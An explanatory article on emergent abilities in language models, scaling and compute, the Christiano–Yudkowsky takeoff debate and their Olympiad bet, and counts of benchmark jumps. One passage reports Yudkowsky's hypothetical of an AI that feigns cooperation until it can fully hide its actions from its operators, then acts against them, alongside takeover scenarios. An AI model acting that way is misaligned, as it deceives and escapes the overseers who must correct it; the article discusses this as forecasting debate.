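# Do language models gain abilities in sudden jumps as they are scaled up, and do such jumps make a rapid AI takeoff plausible?

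## What a capability jump is and what a hundredfold increase in model size involves

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next in a text. Developers train one by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its predictions fit a huge body of writing. Since 2018 they have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, and the average quality of the predictions has risen smoothly. Some abilities have improved less evenly. For example, models of several sizes fail almost completely at adding three-digit numbers, and then a larger model of the same design can do it.

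A capability jump is a gain much larger than expected from the trend across smaller or earlier models. Jumps matter to AI risk researchers because a new model might have a dangerous ability that nobody could find in its smaller predecessors. If the jump were in AI research skill, the new model might also speed up work on its successor, and AI might go from useful to overwhelmingly powerful before anyone had time to react.

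Chris Olah, who studies what neural networks compute internally, remarked in October 2021 that anyone who compares models of different sizes on a task such as arithmetic "often observes" a size at which performance improves discontinuously. His remark appears in *Interpretability*, in which Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead (2021) invited research proposals on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Olah wanted researchers to find out what changes inside the network at those points, and whether they could detect a change without knowing beforehand which behavior to watch.

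A reader of the post asked whether "often" was accurate, since the only examples they knew were addition, multiplication and symbol substitution in GPT-3, the model OpenAI described in May 2020. Another commenter added rewriting text in a different style, learning a task from instructions, summarizing after reinforcement learning (training by reward), and criticizing one's own answers to math word problems. The commenter thought translation, programming and dialogue might also belong on the list, but would have to check. According to the commenter, these abilities "kick in" somewhere between models of about 1 billion parameters and models of 10 billion to 1 trillion.

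That reply is weaker evidence of a sudden jump than it looks. If a technique fails at 1 billion parameters and works at 175 billion, the ability might have improved steadily over that more than hundredfold increase. The reader asked for graphs with model size on the horizontal axis, and the commenter thought one could usually find them in the papers but didn't post any in the thread.

Dan Elton, whose doctorate was in molecular dynamics simulation, was more skeptical in *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* (2022). By his reading, performance on most tasks in the GPT-3 paper improves smoothly with model size, and the exceptions are addition, subtraction and symbol substitution. He argued that even those curves are steep but not discontinuous, so "phase change" is the wrong name for them. Soon after publication, he added a note about a rapid rise in performance at transcribing the phonetic alphabet,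 and he pointed to further examples that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had collected. Later in 2022, researchers compiled a list of 137 such abilities, after which the quality of the examples mattered more than their number.

### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A model's size is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, it contains. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

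Text enters the model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The program that splits the text, called a tokenizer, may split numbers irregularly, so a model must learn which digits each token stands for before it can learn to add. One forum commenter suspected that this explained the steep arithmetic curves, and predicted that models given numbers as single digits would learn arithmetic more smoothly and at a much smaller size.

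During training, the model predicts each next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Loss measures how bad the predictions are, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30.

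Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, in FLOP. A rule of thumb for ordinary models puts it at six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

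A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or compute. In a common form, loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power. With an exponent of −0.05, close to what OpenAI researchers fitted in 2020, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about a fifth. Wei and colleagues note that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and answers to addition problems make up a tiny share of that text. So a researcher can predict the next model's loss quite well without knowing whether the model will be able to add.

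Most tests of these abilities involve no further training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues (2020) used few-shot prompting, which puts a handful of solved examples in the prompt (the text the model receives) and has the model complete an unsolved one. The parameters stay fixed, so the model can learn from the examples only while reading them. "Zero-shot" ordinarily means that the prompt has no solved examples, but Brown and colleagues note that some researchers had used the word for any test without parameter updates, with or without examples. They preferred the term "in-context learning".

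Most of the later dispute is about a definition from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it. On a test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA models did not improve until 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP, around five times as large on both measures. The threshold therefore depends on both the task and the model family, and Wei and colleagues say that better training data could lower it.

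### Jumps against scale, in time, and in consequences

People use "jump" for at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

A jump against scale is a gain far above the trend through smaller models, when models are ordered by size or training compute rather than by date. For example, Brown and colleagues reported on eight GPT-3 models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, in a single paper, so their arithmetic curve has no time axis.

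Sudden gains also occur within one training run, with the model's size fixed. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) describes an early case in the first GPT, from 2018, whose ability to tell positive from negative sentences rose sharply at some point during its month of training on eight processors. The forum thread also mentions a related effect, grokking, in which a small network trained on exact calculations moves abruptly to near-perfect accuracy. The commenter who had supplied the list of examples was wary of mixing these gains with jumps across model sizes, because a spike within a run can come from something as trivial as a drop in the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The commenter considered it an open question whether the two phenomena share a cause.

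A jump in time is a gain that arrives well before its date. A convenient unit is years of progress at the earlier rate, which the research group AI Impacts has applied to the history of other technologies. One fits a trend to the earlier record, reads off the value v′ that the trend gives for the day of the new result, and compares it with the new value v:

years of progress = (v − v′) / (earlier gain per year)

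If the best score on a test has been rising by 6 points a year and the trend predicts 50 today, a model that scores 62 is 12 points, or two years of progress, ahead. For a quantity that grows by a constant factor each year, the same calculation uses logarithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a model trained with 25 times the compute that the trend predicts is also two years ahead.

The measure doesn't work well for cases like GPT-3's arithmetic. If all earlier models scored about zero, the earlier gain per year is also about zero, and any success counts as an enormous number of years of progress. Such cases need a finer score on which the earlier models differ. The result also depends on the length of the record and the curve fitted to it, so half a year of apparent progress may be noise, while ten years probably isn't.

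A jump in consequences is a sudden change in what happens outside the laboratory. It needn't accompany either of the other kinds of jump. A model that suddenly learned three-digit addition would change very little, because calculators can already do it. But reliability might improve slowly until it becomes worthwhile to hand a whole job to a machine, and the effects could then arrive quickly even though test scores never jumped.

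GPT-3 illustrates how much an increase in size can differ from a jump in capability. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the essayist Gwern Branwen recalled that readers of the GPT-3 paper at first saw a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 with only moderate gains on benchmarks (standard tests), and that many thought it a waste. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist called it "just a bigger GPT-2". That is a fair description of the design, but it leaves open what the extra size added to the model's abilities.

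### What "100 times" means

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has to be measured in training compute instead. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 65 times GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³. People loosely call both steps hundredfold, but the first is an increase in parameters and the second in compute, and a hundredfold increase in parameters can require 10,000 times the compute.

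The compute needed to train a model 100 times larger depends on whether the amount of training data also changes. OpenAI used the same number of tokens for each model in the GPT-3 family, so compute grew in proportion to size. In Wei and colleagues' table, size and compute both rise about 13.5 times from the 13-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion-parameter one. If the number of tokens stays the same, a model 100 times larger takes 100 times the compute.

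In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that this is a poor way to use compute, and that the number of tokens should grow roughly in proportion to model size. Their model Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and used similar training compute, but it performed better. If data grows in proportion, 100 times the parameters means 100 times the tokens, so by the rule of thumb training takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 times the compute.

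One can turn these factors into time. If the compute behind leading models grows by a factor g each year, an increase by a factor F takes ln F / ln g years. Taking g as 5, which is close to Epoch AI's estimates of recent growth:

| Step | Increase in training compute | Time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (estimate) | 65 times | 2.6 years |
| 100 times the size, same data | 100 times | 2.9 years |
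| 100 times the size, data in proportion | 10,000 times | 5.7 years |

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 2.8 years after the GPT-3 paper, which is about when one would have expected it by this calculation. GPT-3 came only about 15 months after GPT-2 was announced.

Sparse models make "size" harder to interpret. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A sparse mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. If a developer replaced each block of a dense model with 100 experts and used one per token, those parts would have 100 times the parameters, but the operations per token would hardly change. For sparse models, it is better to report total parameters and parameters active per token separately, or to compare training compute. Compute is also an incomplete measure, since Chinchilla and Gopher used nearly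 the same amount but differ in ability. Wei and colleagues concluded that no single number captures scale.

### From scale to takeoff

An ability that jumps with scale may still improve gradually over time, because developers take time to scale models up. Suppose accuracy on a task goes from 10% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in compute. On a graph with a few widely spaced models, the rise looks sudden. But if compute grows fivefold a year, accuracy rises by about 24 points a year for almost three years, and anyone who tests the models released in between will see it rising. The change would be much faster if the whole rise took place within one doubling of compute, which takes only about five months.

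An ability that rises smoothly with scale can also jump over time. If a developer suddenly uses ten times as much compute as the trend would give, it reaches that scale 1.4 years early, and the ability jumps because the developer decided to spend more, not because the model crossed a threshold.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects roughly continuous progress, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19% a year. In a fast takeoff, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, considers more plausible, decisive capability arrives without that four-year doubling first. A steep rise in an ability with model size can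 contribute to a fast takeoff only if developers scale through the steep range quickly and the ability matters a great deal, as the ability to do AI research would.

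## What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about

Christiano and Yudkowsky both think that very powerful AI is coming and that it is dangerous, but they disagree about the years just before it arrives. Christiano expects those years to be visibly strange, with AI companies earning trillions of dollars and the world economy speeding up. Yudkowsky expects them to look fairly normal until shortly before very powerful AI arrives.

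Christiano made his case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in an online chat, and the two then argued about it directly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript, and the argument continued in the comments.

### Christiano's case

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff counts doublings of world output, which he treats as a rough gauge of AI's other effects, including military power. He argues against a fast takeoff, in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without spending time at 30%. He adds that "slow" is slightly misleading, because AI changes the world sooner in a slow takeoff. The weaker systems that come before the very powerful ones already have large effects. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to be more years away.

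The essay's central argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great, so the most powerful system would arrive in a world that its predecessors had already transformed.

Christiano's argument rests largely on economic incentives. Suppose someone can raise a sum X to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise X/2 to train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would then collect six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to a still weaker system before that one. Competition keeps the gaps between successive systems small, because once many well-funded groups have tried all the easy improvements, it is hard for any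 one group to find a huge improvement that the others missed.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to general intelligence. If generality is very useful, developers will want it early and will accept a slow or expensive version rather than wait for a good one. He also infers little about AI from the gap between chimpanzees and humans, because AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, whereas evolution did not select either species for usefulness.

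### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky grants that one can nearly always find a slightly worse precursor if one looks hard enough, but he denies that the precursor must have had a comparable effect. A system might contain 95% of its successor's technology and have much less than 10% of its impact. He asked for the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value, and for the cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin, had most of the same ideas, and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also cites nuclear weapons and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. These examples show that a precursor with similar technology can have far less impact. But Yudkowsky picked them because they are striking, so they don't show how often this happens.

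His more interesting argument is about thresholds in the world outside the AI. An AI might want to act against its operators but be able to hide only 95% of the meaning of what it does. It would get caught if it acted, so it does nothing and appears cooperative. A later version that can hide everything is free to act. The AI's behavior then changes from apparent cooperation to acting against its operators, even though its skill at concealment has risen by only five percentage points, perhaps smoothly.

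Regulation is another such threshold, and it is the main reason Yudkowsky doesn't expect AI to show up in economic growth. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. He thinks much the same is true of houses, aircraft and medical technology. He thinks growth will most likely stay at around 5% a year until some AI is capable enough to ignore the rules, and that everybody will then die within seconds. He is willing to predict that output won't double over four years before it doubles within one year, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as the one-year doubling.

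Yudkowsky also doubts that investors will know where to put their money. Trillions of dollars could go into AI research while the decisive idea lies slightly outside the areas getting most of the money. A group might then spend $1 billion on that idea before anyone else had spent $100 million. The Wright brothers, for instance, worked outside the main areas of transport spending. He conceded that AI might instead develop as chipmaking has, through many small improvements that all the competitors can see coming. But he wouldn't assume that it will, and he thinks everyone dies in that case too.

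### Christiano's answers

Christiano replied that AI should overtake human researchers roughly when it becomes as fast as they are. He saw no reason why this would happen only once AI could double its own capability in ten seconds. He pictured AI at some point doubling the productivity of the whole field of AI research, with the next doubling taking perhaps six months and the one after that three months.

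This is still an explosion. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

and it never exceeds two years, however many doublings there are. So Christiano's view allows events to move extremely fast in the end. What it adds is a period of visible acceleration first. By the same logic, if some system could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could do so in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to take off.

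On investment, Christiano said that an upset like AlphaGo's happens when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had led, and that even then the jump is worth only a few years of progress. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on research and development for AI and about $100 billion for hardware. He expected spending to reach something like trillions of dollars before the decisive period, and thought it would be hard to surprise the people in a field that large.

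Christiano said that this argument depends on how quickly spending grows. His view would move toward Yudkowsky's if the industry went from having spent $100 billion in its whole history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a fast takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing.

On regulation, Christiano listed things that AI could help produce in quantity: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and everything that goes into a data center. He thought some governments might block all this, but found it improbable that every government would. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky didn't rule that out, and agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look much more like Christiano's story than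 his own.

By the end of the conversation, Christiano had mainly changed his view of what Yudkowsky predicts. He had assumed that someone who expects a world-ending system to appear suddenly would also expect hugely profitable products to do so. Yudkowsky doesn't, because he thinks bureaucracy would block them. This makes the disagreement harder to test, since both views are compatible with a long run of AI products that improve gradually and earn a little more each year.

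### The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3

Each man counts GPT-3 as evidence for his own side. Yudkowsky said that a whole range of abilities "just seemed to simultaneously click" between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano wrote that GPT-3 felt "much (much) closer" to the future he had thought most likely than to Yudkowsky's.

Matthew Barnett, a commenter, backed Christiano with a graph of successive language models' performance on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. He measured performance in perplexity, another way of expressing loss. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but he estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same point one or two years later. Barnett suggested that this modest jump came from OpenAI's decision to spend heavily on compute.

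Gwern Branwen thought this answer was precise but addressed the wrong question. GPT-3 impressed people because it could do things that GPT-2 couldn't, and you can't tell from the scores that a model at 0.80 bits per character will be useful while one at 0.90 will be largely useless.

Branwen suspected that the smooth curve is a sum of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped ones. Each stays flat for a while, rises quickly and levels off. Because the rises come at different scales, they hardly show in the combined curve. If that is right, Barnett's smooth graph and Yudkowsky's "click" may both accurately describe the same model.

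Barnett answered that researchers do study how perplexity relates to performance on particular tasks, and that he would be surprised to find many relationships that were far from linear. He gave the example of a Google chatbot whose replies people rated as more sensible and specific as its perplexity improved, with the ratings rising almost linearly. He allowed that arithmetic might be an exception. By this point the two disagreed about how common such exceptions are, which could be checked by counting them.

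Both sides offered these readings of GPT-3 after the fact, which weakens them. Branwen asked whether anyone had said in 2018 which abilities would appear at which model size, and Barnett knew of no one who had. Yudkowsky similarly complained to Christiano that being unsurprised in retrospect isn't enough, though his own remark about things clicking was also made in retrospect. He credited Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, with predicting GPT-2 and GPT-3 while at OpenAI.

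### What scaling curves could settle

Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether graphs of loss against model size would look distinctive when a model reached the "real core of generality", Yudkowsky's term for whatever allows humans, whose brains evolved for problems like chipping handaxes, to build spaceships. Yudkowsky asked whether such graphs had jumped when transformers, the type of neural network used in the GPT models, were added to them. Christiano thought they had not, although he had only one good graph in mind. Yudkowsky then said it would not much contradict his view if the world-ending technology produced no big jump on existing tasks but improved much faster on some tasks that weren't yet popular.

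Yudkowsky makes no firm prediction about scaling curves, but Christiano does. He expects a model to get better and more useful fairly smoothly with each doubling of scale, and he expects developers to build the first version of a technology somewhat before it is good enough to be a very big deal. The table shows how some possible findings bear on the two views.

| Finding | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
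|---|---|---|
| Average loss falls smoothly with scale | Expects it | Allows it |
| A minor skill, such as three-digit addition, appears suddenly | Allows it | Allows it |
| Income from AI products rises smoothly for years | Expects it | Allows it |
| A project costing $1 billion leads at once to $100 billion a year in revenue | Would be astonished | Allows it, but expects regulation to get in the way |
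| World output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | Expects it | Considers it very unlikely |

The top three rows cover most of what researchers can measure today, and none of them distinguishes Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's. A sudden gain in the ability to add numbers is not evidence against Christiano's view, because his argument is about abilities that many well-funded groups are competing to improve. A large jump in something like programming ability would be much harder for him to explain, particularly if no weaker programming system had been worth paying for.

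Jumps in ordinary skills are different from a jump at the point where AI can do research without human help. A skill like addition might jump because of the way a network learns it. Yudkowsky expects a sudden change at the research threshold because he thinks the feedback loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out just below a critical point and runs away just above it. On this view, research skill could rise smoothly through that point and the results would still be abrupt. His argument about the threshold would therefore survive even if every benchmark improved smoothly from now on, and sudden gains in a hundred minor skills would do little to support it.

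Christiano rejected the idea of such a threshold. But he noted that someone could believe that research accelerates continuously and still expect the danger to arrive abruptly, and said it would be harder to get predictions from this combination of views.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano had been pressing throughout for a bet on almost any topic in AI, science or technology, but it was hard to find one. Both tend to extrapolate existing trends over the next few years, and when they differ, it is usually because Yudkowsky gives a surprising event a somewhat higher probability. If one person says 20% and the other 5%, the outcome of a single event is only weak evidence of who is right, so they would need a batch of such questions. Yudkowsky said it would be very difficult to find anything that he thought 75% likely within five years and Christiano thought only 25% likely.

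Yudkowsky named events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy, $10 trillion spent on training a single model, and fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but he didn't expect the programmers' salaries, and he didn't expect such an expensive training run until after the world had faced the main danger from AI.

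They did find one question, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best high school students attempt six problems. In November 2021 Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by the end of 2025 below 4%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. At the time, the median forecast for an AI gold medal on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 2039, with about an 8% chance by 2025. Christiano then doubled his figure after seeing that in some past years solving four of the six problems was enough for gold.

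*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the final terms of the bet, which was on whether an AI built before the contest would earn gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under time limits like those for human contestants. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which his rules usually identified as problem 6.

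The stake was credibility, and one can calculate how much of it was at risk. An observer who trusts the two forecasters equally should compare the probabilities they gave to what happened:

- if an AI wins gold: 16% / 8% = 2, or one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky
- if no AI does: 92% / 84% ≈ 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit for Christiano

In 2024 an AI system from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Christiano had said beforehand that he wouldn't count a silver or bronze medal for either side. Some traders on a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, then wanted to test new models on the 2024 problems and settle the question early. Christiano told them that at this point he would judge only by the 2025 contest, because the AI had to exist before the problems did.

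In July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-medal result on the International Math Olympiad just after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind announced its own the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, says the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language over two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei gave the score as 35 points out of 42 in an announcement that Willison reposted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. That score equals full marks on five problems, and the model failed to solve problem 6. The prediction market resolved in Yudkowsky's favor, and a commenter on the bet reports that Christiano confirmed the outcome.

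Christiano wrote in 2022 that if an AI won a gold medal, he would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to something like 40%. He said he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. By his own rule, his probability of a fast takeoff should now be between 30% and 50%.

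He also listed reasons to treat the bet as a narrow test. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, so the bet mostly tested his intuition about an unfamiliar field. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in theorem proving, and his claim that progress is continuous applies to crowded fields. The last reason now looks weaker than the others, because OpenAI says it won with an experimental general-purpose language model rather than a system designed for the Olympiad, and such models were among the most crowded parts of AI by 2025.

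On the other hand, someone could have won this bet without holding Yudkowsky's theory. A commenter who took his side for different reasons believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Another commenter objected that the bet compared a few hours of Christiano's thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, which is a poor proxy for their views about intelligence, and Christiano largely agreed. Progress was also much faster than Christiano had expected, but with the silver medal a year earlier, people watching the contest did see a slightly worse AI before the one that won.

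## How many jumps have been counted on benchmarks

Barnett and Branwen disagreed about how many abilities depart from the smooth curve of average loss. The largest count comes from Jason Wei, then at Google and the first author of the paper that defined emergent abilities. His *137 emergent abilities of large language models* addresses whether such abilities are rare by listing every example he knew. Most of the 137 come from two collections of tests and a few comparisons between a small model and a much larger one, so the count is based on far fewer than 137 independent observations.

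### Three of the cases

GPT-3's arithmetic is the best-known case and one of the sharpest. The rise begins at 13 billion parameters, and the next smaller model has 6.7 billion, so it begins within a doubling of both size and training compute. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei redrew the graph with a linear horizontal axis instead of a logarithmic one, and the spike remained. The ability to add and subtract numbers with four or five digits appeared only in the 175-billion-parameter model.

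In the Word in Context benchmark, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, did better than guessing. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 might have failed because it reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM also reads only from left to right, but the version with 540 billion parameters, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, beat chance. More scale was enough without changing the reading direction, although nobody could have predicted this from the earlier models' flat scores.

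The third case is chain-of-thought prompting, a technique in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues count a technique as emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until the model is large enough. In Google's LaMDA models, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting on math word problems only from about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters. Wei and Tay (2022) report in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* that a model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP solved 57% of a set of grade-school math problems with chain-of-thought prompting.

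Some thresholds are lower. A LaMDA model with only 40 million parameters, trained with 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, already did better at eight-digit addition when researchers trained it to write out its working, a technique called a "scratchpad". PaLM needed about 28,000 times as much compute to pass Word in Context. An ability that appears in a very small model can therefore count as emergent, provided that someone tested even smaller ones.

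### What is on the list

Of the 137 entries, 67 come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. Another 51 are subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, including law, history and physics. Seven are single tasks from other papers, such as Word in Context, and 12 are prompting or training techniques.

These counts are hard to interpret without totals. The 51 MMLU subjects are 89% of those on the exam. The 19 single tasks and techniques have no total, because nobody has listed everything researchers tried. A prompting technique that helps small and large models equally, for example, would not have been counted.

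BIG-Bench has the most informative total, because Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 of the tasks they examined, including the ones that didn't jump. Two of them did this by hand, and they labeled a task emergent only if both were confident. They acknowledge that "near-random" is partly a matter of judgment, and published the full lists, which give these totals:

| What happens as models get larger | Tasks | Share |
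|---|---|---|
| Near chance at first, then well above it | 67 | 32% |
| Smooth improvement | 58 | 28% |
| No model beats chance | 45 | 21% |
| Above chance, but unrelated to scale | 27 | 13% |
| Performance gets worse | 5 | 2% |
| Too few examples, incomplete results or hard to classify | 8 | 4% |

Larger models clearly do better on 125 of these tasks, and slightly more than half of those improvements are sudden. That share is much larger than Barnett seems to have expected when he allowed that arithmetic might be an exception, but it is far below the 89% found on MMLU.

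The 45 flat tasks will tend to raise the count of emergent abilities over time. If every model so far has scored at chance on a task, the first model to do well will make it emergent by definition, unless the score rises very slowly. Word in Context moved from flat to emergent this way when PaLM came out.

Arithmetic appears in several rows of the table. Wei and colleagues class "modified arithmetic" as emergent, five versions of "simple arithmetic" as smooth, and "multistep arithmetic" as flat. They list the task called "arithmetic" as hard to classify, because it emerges at about 1 billion parameters and they had no category for that. So the label for a skill like arithmetic depends partly on how difficult the questions are for the models tested.

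Wei and colleagues also compared the share of emergent tasks across the keywords that BIG-Bench's contributors had attached to their tasks. They found no clear trend, and most keywords had fewer than 20 tasks. The share was highest for analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. They were surprised that it was fairly low for arithmetic and mathematics.

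### Scoring the shape of a curve

Sorting by eye leaves room for disagreement, so the BIG-Bench researchers also defined two numerical scores. *Linearity* is high when performance improves reliably with scale, and *breakthroughness* is high when it improves suddenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas. One puts the models in order of scale and takes the differences between the scores of neighboring models, which can be called steps. Then:

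linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

Here I is the highest score minus the lowest. It is made negative if the model with the highest score is smaller than the model with the lowest.

Linearity and breakthroughness differ only in that linearity uses a mean and breakthroughness uses a median. Suppose five models score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. Every step is 20, so linearity and breakthroughness are both 80 / 20 = 4. If the models instead score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80, the one large step dominates the mean, so linearity falls to about 2.1. But the median step is only 1, so breakthroughness rises to 80.

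BIG-Bench's developers found that tasks with gradual gains often depend on knowledge or memorization, while tasks with breakthroughs often involve several steps or components, or strict scoring, which may account for some of the suddenness. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives three examples of tasks with high breakthroughness: detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements, and modified arithmetic. Wei and colleagues also class the figures of speech and arithmetic tasks as emergent, but they list the chemical elements task as improving smoothly. A formula and a pair of human judges can therefore classify the same task differently.

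The formula doesn't require the small models to be near chance, and it gives the same result for scores of 0, 77, 78, 79 and 80 as for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80, although in the first case the jump comes between the two smallest models. It also doesn't work with only three model sizes. Three sizes give two steps, and the median of two numbers is the same as their mean, so linearity and breakthroughness are always equal. The formula therefore can't be used on PaLM alone, which Google trained at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

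With three model sizes, one can instead draw a straight line through the scores of the two smaller models, with size on a logarithmic scale, and measure how far the largest model's score lies above it. If PaLM 8B scores 30% on some task and PaLM 62B scores 40%, the line gives about 51% for PaLM 540B. An actual score of 80% would be a jump of 29 points. Google's researchers used a test of this kind and found discontinuous gains on about a quarter of BIG-Bench tasks. The test is rough because a line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit can't show whether a straight line was the right forecast.

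That quarter isn't directly comparable with Wei's figures. He credits only 25 of the 210 BIG-Bench tasks (12%) to PaLM 540B. His count is lower partly because his definition requires earlier models to be near chance, whereas a task can depart from a straight line after starting at 30% or 40%. His definition also excludes tasks that GPT-3 or LaMDA had already managed.

Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, report that the same PaLM models' average score on 58 BIG-Bench tasks rises smoothly, in proportion to the logarithm of model size, much as earlier models' scores did.

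### How many separate jumps there are

The MMLU entries are the weakest part of the list. Wei credits 44 of the 51 subjects to Chinchilla 70B and the other seven to Chinchilla 7B. All the subjects use the same format, a question with four possible answers, so one change between the two models could raise scores in dozens of subjects at once. For instance, the larger model might have become able to match an answer to its letter, so that what it already knew about geography or nutrition started to show in its score. Even if that explanation is wrong, the 44 jumps aren't independent, because they come from testing the same two models on similar sets of questions.

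Luck may explain some of the seven subjects credited to Chinchilla 7B. On a subject with 100 questions, a model that guesses gets 25 right on average, but it has about a 4% chance of getting at least 33 right. Across 57 such subjects, we would expect it to do that well on two or three. According to Wei and colleagues, Chinchilla 7B averages about 25% in each of MMLU's four broad subject areas.

The number of MMLU subjects counted as emergent differs between the paper and the later list. A table in the paper has 26 subjects emerging with Gopher 280B and 30 with Chinchilla 70B, while the later list has 44 with Chinchilla 70B and none with Gopher. Counting all of MMLU as a single entry shortens the later list from 137 entries to 87.

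Other entries overlap too. "Modified arithmetic" in BIG-Bench includes three-digit addition and subtraction, which is also a separate entry from the GPT-3 paper. Chain-of-thought prompting appears four times, in its basic form, in a version for several languages, in a version without solved examples, and in one that takes a majority vote over several chains of reasoning. These are all useful techniques, but they presumably all depend on the model's ability to reason in steps.

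Whether a benchmark shows a jump can depend on which models are tested. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, is on the list because Gopher's score jumped at 280 billion parameters. But when Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-Bench tasks, they put TruthfulQA among those where performance is above chance and uncorrelated with scale.

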